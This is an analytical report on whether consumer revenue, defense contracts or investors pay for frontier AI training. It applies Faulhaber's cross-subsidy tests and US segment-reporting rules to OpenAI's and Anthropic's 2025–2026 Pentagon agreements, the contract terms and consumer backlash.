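# Cross-subsidy between consumer AI products and defense work inside frontier labs

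## What a cross-subsidy is and how to test for one

Frontier AI companies, which train the largest and most capable AI models, sell closely related versions of those models to individuals, businesses and armed forces. A person might pay a monthly fee for a chatbot while an army uses a version of the same model under a government contract. The firm trained the model once, at great expense. The question is whether the subscriber, the army or the investors who cover the firm's losses paid for that training.

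A cross-subsidy occurs when one line of a firm's business brings in less revenue than the cost it adds to the firm, and another line makes up the difference. In this report, the commercial line is everything a firm sells to individuals and businesses, and the defense line is everything it sells to armed forces and military agencies, directly or through a contractor. *Maximizing the U.S. Postal Service's Profits from Competitive Products* (Sidak, 2015) distinguishes a cross-subsidy, which moves money within one firm, from an ordinary subsidy, which comes from outside the firm, usually from a government.

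Money, people, and technology such as models can all pass between the consumer and defense lines, in either direction. Chatbot subscriptions can pay for a training run whose product an army later uses, and a military contract can pay for security work that the firm later sells to banks. Engineers hired for one line can spend half a year on the other. The economists' tests count only money, so a shared model or a borrowed engineer affects the result only if somebody puts a price on it. A firm can do that with a transfer price, which is what one part of the firm charges another for something shared. Charging the defense line nothing for access to a model makes that line look very cheap to run, while charging it a high price makes it look like a drain on the company.

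### Shared costs and economies of scope

A hypothetical firm spends 100 units of money training its model, 40 running it for commercial users, and 5 on work that only the military needs, such as installing the model on classified networks. Its total spending is 145.

Training is a shared cost because it serves both lines and would remain if one of them closed. Two separate firms would each have to train a model, so one would spend 140 and the other 105, for a total of 245. Merging would save them 100. Economists call this an economy of scope, which exists when making two products together costs less than making them separately.

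Such savings are common in real firms. Ding (2023) used panel data from the US Economic Census to test the usual assumption that a firm makes each of its products separately, and rejected it. Ding attributes the savings to knowledge being non-rivalrous, meaning that using it in one place leaves just as much for use elsewhere. A firm that builds up knowledge to produce more in one industry therefore also raises its output in its other industries. Ding estimates that joint production lowers prices by about 0.04% for each 1% rise in output, a quarter of the typical estimate for increasing returns in the whole economy. The effect is concentrated in knowledge-intensive industries, including electronics and aerospace.

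AI developers fit this description well, though not completely. A trained model is almost entirely non-rivalrous, because the army's use of a copy takes nothing away from subscribers. But chips and engineers being used for defense work can't serve consumer products at the same time. When capacity is short, the true cost of the defense line includes the commercial sales the firm gave up. Treating all of the company's costs as shared therefore understates the cost of the defense line.

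### Faulhaber's two tests

The standard tests come from a 1975 article by the economist Gerald Faulhaber on pricing in public enterprises. Pittman (2010), in *Against the Stand-Alone-Cost Test in U.S. Freight Rail Regulation*, explains the article's basic idea that prices are free of subsidy if no group of customers pays more than it would pay to supply itself. A group that pays more has a reason to break away, even where a single supplier would be cheapest overall.

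Under the incremental cost test, a line of business receives a subsidy if its revenue is less than the firm would save by dropping that line and keeping the rest. Under the stand-alone cost test, a line subsidizes another if its revenue is more than it would cost to run that line alone, with nothing shared. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, a guide from the country's competition regulator, the ACCC, uses the incremental cost test to find the recipient of a cross-subsidy and the stand-alone cost test to find its source.

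In the invented firm, the defense line has an incremental cost of 5 and a stand-alone cost of 105. For the commercial line, the figures are 40 and 140. If commercial customers pay 137 and the military pays 8, the firm breaks even and there is no cross-subsidy, because 8 is more than 5 and 137 is less than 140. The military covers its own 5 and contributes 3 to training. If commercial customers instead pay 143 and the military pays 2, the firm still breaks even, but the defense line gets a subsidy of 3, because the military pays 3 less than the cost it adds and commercial customers pay 3 more than the same service would cost them without a defense line.

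The two gaps have to match. Write TC(c, d) for the total cost of serving both lines, TC(c, 0) for the cost of serving the commercial line alone, and R for revenue:

- Breaking even means R(commercial) + R(defense) = TC(c, d).
- The defense line passes the incremental cost test if R(defense) ≥ TC(c, d) − TC(c, 0).
- Subtracting the second line from the first leaves R(commercial) ≤ TC(c, 0), which is the stand-alone cost test for the commercial line.

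Sidak gives this proof and credits Faulhaber with the general result. If a firm breaks even, an outsider can use the result to check whether the defense line is getting a subsidy by looking only at the commercial one.

The tests allow a wide range of prices, and the range widens as the shared cost grows. With total revenue held at 145, the military could pay anything from 5 to 105 without either line subsidising the other. At 5 it would contribute nothing to training, but under Faulhaber's definition chatbot users would not be subsidising it, because they would have had to pay for the training anyway. Many people would still call this a subsidy. Faulhaber did not claim that subsidy-free prices were fair, and Pittman quotes his 1975 article denying that they are "morally superior" to others. If a lab passes the test, its military work costs subscribers nothing extra, but they may object to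 it for other reasons.

Competition would make a cross-subsidy test unnecessary in a contestable market, where entry is free and leaving costs nothing. If a lab in such a market charged its commercial customers more than their stand-alone cost, a rival with no defense line could undercut it and take them. Pittman points out that railroads are nothing like that, and a business that requires an enormous training run before the first sale is not much like it either. Rivals that have already trained their own models do put some limit on what a lab can charge, but how tight a limit is an empirical question.

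### What counts as the added cost

Incremental cost is easier to define than to measure. Sidak criticises a 2014 paper John Panzar wrote for the US postal regulator for treating the cost of adding a product as equal to the saving from dropping it. A firm that drops a product does not recover the money it sank into launching it. For a defense line, those costs would include security accreditation and the engineering behind a classified version. On Sidak's view, they belong in the incremental cost even though closing the line would no longer save them.

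The tests also treat the line of business in question as if it were added last. The US Postal Service argues that parcels add little cost because its delivery network already exists, and Sidak replies that the network no longer mainly carries letters. An AI company can make the same argument about its defense line, and the argument is reasonable if the company would have trained exactly the same model for its commercial users. If a military customer's needs led the company to make the model larger or train it on additional material, the extra training cost is a cost of the defense line.

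Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, reviewed thirty years of use and found that people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests. One easy mistake is to test each product line only by itself. Sidak stresses that every combination of products must also pass. Suppose the invented firm also spends 10 on a system for running its model inside a customer's own data center, which business customers and the military both need but chatbot users do not. Dropping only one of those two groups would not save the 10, so neither group's incremental cost includes it. Each could pass separately even if their combined revenue did not cover the 10 and chatbot subscriptions paid for it.

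Stand-alone cost has a worse problem because the stand-alone firm does not exist. According to Pittman, when the US rail regulator made this test part of its procedure, shippers who thought they were paying too much had to design an imaginary railroad that carried only the traffic they chose. One of these railroads ran for 1,400 miles through five states. In another case, litigants argued over whether trains should wait 30, 45, 60 or 90 minutes at the points where traffic changed hands. The regulator estimated that shippers spent nearly $5 million a case.

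The same kind of dispute could arise over the imaginary AI company. The figure of 105 for supplying the military alone is right only if the military would need the same model. It might accept a smaller one or adapt a model that anyone can download, and the stand-alone cost could then be much lower. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* sets the ceiling at the cost of the next best alternative, whether that is another supplier or another technology. On that reading, the ceiling for the defense line falls whenever a cheap substitute improves.

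### Dividing the training cost by a rule

Many people want a line's cost to include a fair share of the overheads. Fully distributed cost does this by adding to the line's own cost a share of the shared costs, assigned by some rule, commonly share of revenue. In the earlier example with payments of 137 and 8, Faulhaber's tests found no subsidy. The military supplies 5.5% of revenue, so it is assigned 5.5 of the training cost. Adding its own cost of 5 brings the charge to about 10.5, but it paid 8. The defense line now appears to receive a subsidy of 2.5, although no payment or cost has changed.

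Other rules give other answers.

| Rule for dividing the training cost | Training charged to defense | Total cost of defense line | Result on revenue of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No share (incremental cost only) | 0 | 5 | +3 |
| Share of use, if the military makes 2% of queries | 2 | 7 | +1 |
| Share of revenue | 5.5 | 10.5 | −2.5 |
| Share of the lines' own costs | 11.1 | 16.1 | −8.1 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 55 | −47 |

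The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the cost a line adds over every order in which the lines could have arrived. The defense line adds 5 if it comes last and 105 if it comes first, so its charge is 55. Sidak recommends the method for postal costs because the result does not depend on which product the Postal Service introduced first. That is an advantage, but the method also assigns half the cost of the training run to an army that accounts for a small share of the business.

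Under the revenue rule, raising the military's price also raises its share of the training cost, while cutting the price makes the military line look cheaper to run. If total revenue stays the same, the apparent subsidy therefore closes only when the military pays about 16.1, twice what it paid before.

None of these rules is the correct one. Pittman quotes the accounting scholar David Heald, who observed that the parties to disputes over them have strong incentives to back whichever technical solution suits their economic interest. A lab that wants to reassure its subscribers has reason to prefer a rule that assigns the defense line a low cost. A contractor whose government customer reimburses its costs has reason to prefer a rule that assigns the defense work a high cost. Acting on that preference is called cost shifting, and researchers have looked for it in the accounts of defense contractors.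 A company's statement that its defense work "pays for itself" therefore means very little unless the company also states which rule it used.

### Firms that do not break even

Whichever rule is used, the arithmetic so far assumes that revenue equals cost, which is often untrue at the AI labs. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter article relaying figures that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified.

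If commercial revenue in the invented firm falls to 100 and military revenue to 3, the defense line falls 2 short of its incremental cost. Commercial customers are not funding that shortfall, because they pay 100 for a service that would cost 140 to supply alone. Investors cover the firm's total loss of 42, which includes the 2 from the defense line. For this reason, Sidak concludes that the incremental cost test can indicate a cross-subsidy where there is none in a loss-making firm, and that only the stand-alone cost test is appropriate there. However, if commercial prices are low enough, a loss-making firm will pass the stand-alone cost test no matter how little the military pays.

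If the military pays 8 instead of 3, each line covers its own incremental cost, but the firm is still 37 short on the cost of the training that both lines use. Investors are then subsidising the two lines together. The accounts can't show how much of the 37 went to each line, because the split again depends on the rule used to divide the shared cost.

Profits cause the opposite problem. If commercial revenue is 150 and defense revenue is 8, commercial customers pay 10 more than their stand-alone cost, but the defense line more than covers its incremental cost of 5, so the excess goes to shareholders. Faulhaber's 2005 article, as Pittman quotes it, therefore uses only the incremental cost test for firms that earn more than a normal return.

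Whether a firm breaks even depends partly on accounting. The Postal Service reported a loss of $5.3 billion for 2014. Sidak excluded $5.5 billion in payments for retirees' health care that did not correspond to that year's labor, which turned the loss into a small profit. A similar question arises on a larger scale for AI developers, because much of what they spend on training in one year goes into models they will sell in the next. A lab could report a loss every year while it grows and still recover the cost of each model over its life.

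### What a listed company must publish

To run the incremental cost test, an outsider needs the defense line's revenue and its incremental cost. US accounting rules do not specifically require a company to publish either figure.

Topic 280 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 280) governs segment reporting, the part of a listed company's accounts that shows revenue and profit for each part of the business. It applies to companies with publicly traded shares or debt and to those filing to sell them, but not to other private companies. Anthropic came under the standard when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* on October 26, 2026.

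EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), an accounting firm's guide that reprints much of the accounting standard, explains that segments follow the way management runs the company. A part of the business is an operating segment if it can bring in revenue, has separate financial information, and has results that the top decision-maker, often the chief executive, regularly reviews. If the chief executive of an AI company reviews consumer and business results but gets no separate figures for military sales, the company has no defense segment to report. A defense unit that qualifies generally needs separate reporting only if it reaches 10% of the segments' combined revenue, profit or loss, or assets.

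Companies cannot withhold segment information because it would help their competitors. Since their 2024 annual reports, they have also had to disclose more about each segment's expenses, as BDO's *New Segment Reporting Disclosures* describes. But management chooses how to measure each segment's reported profit, including how to divide shared costs.

Segments need not separate military from civilian work either. Oshkosh's *Business Segment Information* shows that the truck maker's Transport segment combines tactical vehicles for armed forces with delivery vans for the US Postal Service. The US government accounted for 92% of the segment's sales in 2025, but that figure does not separate military sales from postal ones. Companies must also report revenue for each group of similar products, but EY notes that the standard does not define "similar". A lab could plausibly treat a model it sells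 to a bank and a model it sells to an army as one product.

Under the rule on major customers, a company that gets 10% or more of its revenue from a single customer must disclose that fact, the amount, and the segments the revenue belongs to. It need not name the customer. The standard (at paragraph 280-10-50-42) counts the whole federal government as one customer. This helps outsiders because a company cannot stay below the threshold by treating the Army and the Navy as different buyers, but it also means that a disclosed federal total can mix revenue from the US Department of Defense with revenue from civilian agencies.

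Each foreign government counts as a separate customer, as does each state. In EY's example, a company that gets 8% of its revenue from the federal government and 4% from a state doesn't have to disclose either. Sales to several allied militaries could likewise total well over 10% of revenue without sales to any one of them reaching 10%. When a lab sells through a defense contractor, the customer on its books may be the contractor, and EY concedes it is not always clear who the customer is.

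Under the 10% rule, a company with revenue of $400 billion could sell almost $40 billion a year to the US government without having to disclose it. The threshold is also a poor test for subsidies, because underpricing lowers revenue and makes a customer less likely to reach 10%. In the invented firm, the military supplied 5.5% of revenue when it covered its costs and 1.4% when it did not. A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check could publish the defense line's revenue and costs anyway, and ASC 280 expressly does not discourage such additional disclosure.

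## OpenAI: a small defense line beside a mass-market chatbot

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a chatbot that more than a billion people use each week, and sells the US military access to closely related models. Publicly recorded military payments are less than 0.1% of its revenue, and even the full advertised value of its main Pentagon agreement would be under 2%, so military money isn't paying for the shared model. Subscribers aren't paying for the military work either, in Faulhaber's sense, because OpenAI spends far more than it charges all its customers combined, and investors make up the difference. It is much less clear whether the military covers the costs added by OpenAI's work for it.

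### From a ban to classified networks

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its technology. The company then deleted that phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons (Kundu, *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*). It later announced a collaboration with the defense startup Anduril. On June 16, 2025, OpenAI gathered its existing government business into an initiative called OpenAI for Government (OpenAI, 2025), and the Pentagon announced an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

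The contract was an Other Transaction agreement, a form that US agencies use for prototypes and that is exempt from most procurement and cost-accounting rules. The contractor was OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a separate legal entity that can keep its own books, but OpenAI has published no accounts for it. If it gets its models and engineers from the rest of the company, its costs depend partly on the transfer price it pays for them.

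In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that Anthropic, Google and xAI had received awards with the same $200 million ceiling. OpenAI's military work at this stage was unclassified. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, hours after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

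OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Many users and civil liberties advocates thought the terms could still allow mass surveillance of Americans. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then approached the Pentagon official Emil Michael to rework them.

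OpenAI published the new language on March 2. It rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers, which the earlier wording had not mentioned. OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services. Altman told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

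Other firms soon joined OpenAI on the classified networks. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The Office of Senator Warren complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released almost no details of the terms. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI also expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI tools.

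### What the four 2025 agreements cover

Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026. The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

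All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon can give a company datasets for testing models on military tasks, and brief it on operations, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, the company briefs the Pentagon on how its models perform and where the technology is heading, comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and forecasts the risks of future models.

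Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, where they play through a simulated situation. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. The Pentagon hoped these activities would let the companies repeatedly test their models on military problems and improve them ("iterative refinement of frontier AI models") for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

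Much of this exchange is hard to price. A researcher who spends a week on a Pentagon exercise loses that time for commercial work, but a Pentagon dataset that exposes a model's weaknesses may teach the company something that helps it serve banks. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, credited coding and cybersecurity products with driving the company's business sales in the third quarter of 2026. Military work on cybersecurity could plausibly improve those products, though there is no public evidence that it has.

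The Pentagon and the companies later expanded the agreements, adding new deliverables. The government redacted the descriptions of these deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders can't estimate what the added work costs.

### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million commitment

The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon could pay OpenAI under the 2025 agreement. When it made the award, it committed $1,999,998, or 1% of that. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial database's copy of the procurement record, still showed a total of about $2.0 million when last updated on March 31, 2026, a month after the classified agreement.

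According to the procurement record, OpenAI's agreement originally ran from June 16, 2025 to June 15, 2026, and the Pentagon later extended it to June 15, 2027. Its ceiling therefore averages $100 million a year over two years. Kundu called it a one-year contract, while Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, described all four awards as lasting two years.

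OpenAI has at least one other military agreement, the larger of the two by money committed. In October 2025, US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks, agreed to pay $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Hardly anyone noticed because, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, the government's main spending website leaves out Other Transaction agreements, and the remaining database now requires a login to view them.

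The two agreements bring the publicly recorded commitments to $5.5 million. The table compares the sums with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and its costs of $34 billion.

| Military revenue | Share of 2025 revenue | How long it would have covered OpenAI's 2025 costs |
|---|---|---|
| $2.0 million (committed under the prototype agreement) | 0.015% | 31 minutes |
| $5.5 million (with Cyber Command) | 0.04% | 1 hour 25 minutes |
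| $100 million (ceiling spread over two years) | 0.8% | 26 hours |
| $200 million (ceiling paid in one year) | 1.5% | 52 hours |

OpenAI has grown a lot since then. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion. At that rate, $100 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue. Third-quarter revenue plus the adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion implies spending of about $227 million a day, which is more than the entire two-year ceiling.

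The $5.5 million probably understates the size of the defense line. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published a price for the classified agreement, and some payments may not appear in public records. Military users can also reach OpenAI's models through a cloud provider, which may then hold the contract. Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners. But the unseen part would have to be enormous to change the overall conclusion. Paying for a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research would have taken $1.9 billion, more than nine times the ceiling.

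### Investors cover the gap

Zitron, who saw OpenAI's audited accounts, gives the most detailed breakdown of its costs in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In 2025, research and development cost $19.18 billion. Cost of revenue, mainly the cost of delivering the service, was $7.5 billion. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion, and administration cost $1.57 billion. About half of OpenAI's spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft. That included $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron believes was mostly spent on training models.

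OpenAI was $20.92 billion short of covering these costs, so the stand-alone cost test applies. Commercial customers paid at most $13.07 billion. They would have overpaid only if the defense line accounted for more than $20.92 billion of OpenAI's costs, and nobody thinks it did.

This conclusion doesn't depend on how one treats spending on future models. Excluding research, costs came to $14.8 billion, $1.73 billion more than customers paid. On that reckoning, investors paid for the research and part of the running costs.

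They were still doing so in late 2026. OpenAI had recently raised the first $11 billion of a new funding round, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is roughly equal to its adjusted operating loss for one quarter.

A company that loses this much would pass the stand-alone cost test whatever the military paid, so passing it doesn't show that the defense line covers its costs. Only the incremental cost test could reveal a shortfall, and OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to run it. Assuming an engineer with a security clearance costs $500,000 a year, $5.5 million pays for 11 of them for a year and leaves nothing for computing or security. Judging by the publicly known sums, the defense line could easily be running at a loss, but it could be profitable if the classified agreement pays well.

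A loss on defense work would be consistent with OpenAI's other government pricing, which has been very low. In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, which is very unlikely to have covered the cost of answering their employees' questions. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the replacement, an offer to federal, state, local and tribal governments that waives a license fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. Because agencies now pay for usage, the new price may cover the incremental cost of serving them, depending on the profit margin in the normal price.

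These offers cover the whole public sector, so they are weak evidence of military prices in particular. They may still involve more money than the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI counts over a million public-sector users of its products, and a million licenses at the normal fee would bring in $180 million a year. Waiving the fee for a million people who would otherwise have paid would cost OpenAI almost as much in one year as the Pentagon could pay it in two.

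### A shared model and shared staff

OpenAI offers governments much the same products it offers everyone else. Its programming interface and coding agent, Codex, are available in a government section of Amazon's cloud that meets Impact Level 5, a Pentagon security standard for sensitive unclassified work. Serving government adds the cost of separate hosting and security approvals, but the cost of the underlying model is shared with the rest of the business. In June 2025 OpenAI also said it would offer the Pentagon custom models for national security "on a limited basis", as Kundu reported.

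OpenAI says it keeps control of both the model and its safeguards in classified work. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI operates what it calls a safety stack, decides what goes into it, and can update it. The stack includes classifiers, which are smaller models that monitor how people use the main one. The company also said it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off".

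Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, defended this arrangement in a post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). She argued that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. By her account, the Pentagon accepted that OpenAI could build its models however it wanted and refuse whatever it wanted, as long as the company did not try to govern military decisions through its usage policy.

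Critics doubt that these controls restrict the military much. An unnamed source told The Verge that mass surveillance and much of the work of finding and tracking a target happen in the cloud anyway, so a cloud-only rule excludes less than it seems to. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the contract's wording leaves leaders room to choose. The Intercept found that the government had redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 contract.

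Running the safeguards takes staff. OpenAI promised that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would stay "in the loop". The February 27 contract allows OpenAI to send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber. The cost of an engineer who works full-time at a command clearly belongs to the defense line, but the cost of a safety researcher who works on both the military system and ChatGPT is harder to assign. OpenAI has not disclosed how it divides such people's time.

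The Pentagon's notice of the 2025 award describes it as a "fixed amount" agreement. The payment would therefore stay the same if OpenAI recorded more of its researchers' time as military work, which removes the usual motive for cost shifting. If the work takes more staff than OpenAI expected, OpenAI bears the extra cost.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One document in the Intercept's lawsuit raised the possibility that the military would get a distinct model. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated contract, labeled P00003, whose deliverables included testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". These models were to be "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed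 an expanded version of P00003 on February 6, 2026.

OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the language before signing, after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had reason to think otherwise, since it had asked only for final contracts and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed at first that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to supply the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI did not provide the full contract either.

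The denials are specific, and a clerical mix-up between versions is believable. The signed text would settle the question, and neither side had released it when The Intercept published its report. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that refuses less. In March 2026, Mulligan had written that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". Her statement is compatible with Evans's only if she was describing the Pentagon's position after it had dropped the request.

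The February 27 contract has the same heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under it. The heading suggests that the deal still included some kind of national security model, which would fit OpenAI's earlier offer of custom models. Such a model would not necessarily contradict the promise about guardrails, since it could refuse fewer requests and still have safeguards.

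The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. To help the military with such tasks, OpenAI would have to change the model's training, its instructions or the filters around it. None of these changes requires training a new model from scratch. Developers can adjust how often a model refuses with a comparatively cheap round of extra training.

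A military variant would thus leave most of the training cost shared. The extra training and testing, repeated for each new model OpenAI releases, would be incremental costs of the defense line. In the invented firm, the 100 for training would stay the same and the 5 specific to the military would rise. A variant would also make the accounts easier to separate, because OpenAI could record the hours and computing time spent on it. It would be less reassuring to subscribers who object to military work, because OpenAI could no longer tell them that the army uses the same model with the same limits.

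### The consumer reaction in March 2026

The classified agreement had an immediate effect on ChatGPT's users. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, 2026, from the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). One-star reviews rose 775% the same day. From February 28 to March 3, daily uninstalls averaged 200% above their level in the previous 30 days.

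Meanwhile, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, reached first place in Apple's US App Store on February 28, up from 124th a month earlier. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) linked the interest to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and to calls on social media to drop ChatGPT. Claude first beat ChatGPT in daily US downloads on March 2, according to Sensor Tower. Anthropic said that its free users had grown more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

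The percentages make the loss of users look larger than it was. Sensor Tower did not report the number of uninstalls, and three or four times a small daily figure may still be small. ChatGPT's daily US users were down only 2% from the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

Figures from Apptopia, another app-data firm, on each app's share of daily US users among the leading chatbot apps help show whether the change lasted.

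| 2026 | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | 13.1% |

Claude's gain lasted at least through the spring. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly briefing, shows its share still rising in April and at roughly 17% by the June edition. But Claude's share of the traffic that chatbots send to other websites slipped from 2.91% to 2.66% in April, after more than doubling in March, according to figures from the analytics firm Statcounter reported by TechRadar (2026).

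ChatGPT's decline is harder to attribute to the Pentagon agreement. Apptopia found that its US share had already fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, with Google's Gemini gaining the most. ChatGPT lost about 3.3 percentage points in February, almost entirely before the agreement, about the same in March, and less than one point in April. These monthly figures don't show that the agreement sped up the decline.

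Many of Claude's new users also seem to have kept ChatGPT. Blacker (2026) reported in *Gen AI Chatbots* that 65.8% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January, and concluded that Claude was not taking mobile users away from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's daily US users had fallen 12% since the start of the year, but people could have left for many reasons.

OpenAI's consumer revenue kept growing. Friar said in November that consumer sales had risen 20% in the third quarter and that subscribers had passed 100 million. ChatGPT also overtook TikTok that quarter to become the world's top-earning app, according to Sensor Tower data in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). The agreement may still have slowed that growth, since nobody can observe how many people would have subscribed without it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware, resigned over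 the agreement on March 7.

Lost subscriptions are part of the incremental cost of the defense line, because OpenAI would have kept that revenue if it had stayed out of military work. Friar said that consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue. At the third-quarter rate, that is about $20 billion a year, or at most $200 per subscriber. Losing 27,500 subscribers for a year would cancel out the $5.5 million in recorded military commitments, before counting what OpenAI saves by not serving them. Losing 500,000, or about one subscriber in 200, would cancel out $100 million a year, the most the prototype agreement could average.

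## Anthropic: what the break with the Pentagon showed

Outsiders who want to estimate a business line's incremental cost normally have to imagine the firm without it. Anthropic came close to providing a real case in 2026, when the Pentagon barred the company's models from its systems after Anthropic refused to remove two limits on how the military could use them.

Anthropic immediately lost sales worth about 1% of its annual revenue, but its finance chief feared losing several billion dollars. Most of that loss would have had to come from customers outside government. The Pentagon's displeasure could therefore do serious harm to Anthropic's commercial business, even though that business depended little on military money.

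### From classified networks to a blacklist

Anthropic's models had run on classified networks since June 2024. Much of the military reached them through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor whose Maven Smart System helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. Anthropic also held one of the four $200 million prototype agreements of 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused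 on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" in the Pentagon's systems. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

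### The case for "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which they called illegal, or in weapons that operate with no human involvement. If that is true, the two bans protect nobody, but they still give a private company a say in military decisions. A commander might have to work out during an operation whether a contract's wording covers it, and the people who wrote that wording are not accountable to voters.

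Officials also worried about depending on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", the numbers that determine a model's behavior. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. To Michael, this raised "material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. According to press reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode.

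Anthropic had a separate argument for each ban. Amodei said current models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to follow the law would therefore still allow much of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent. The company also denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in its models.

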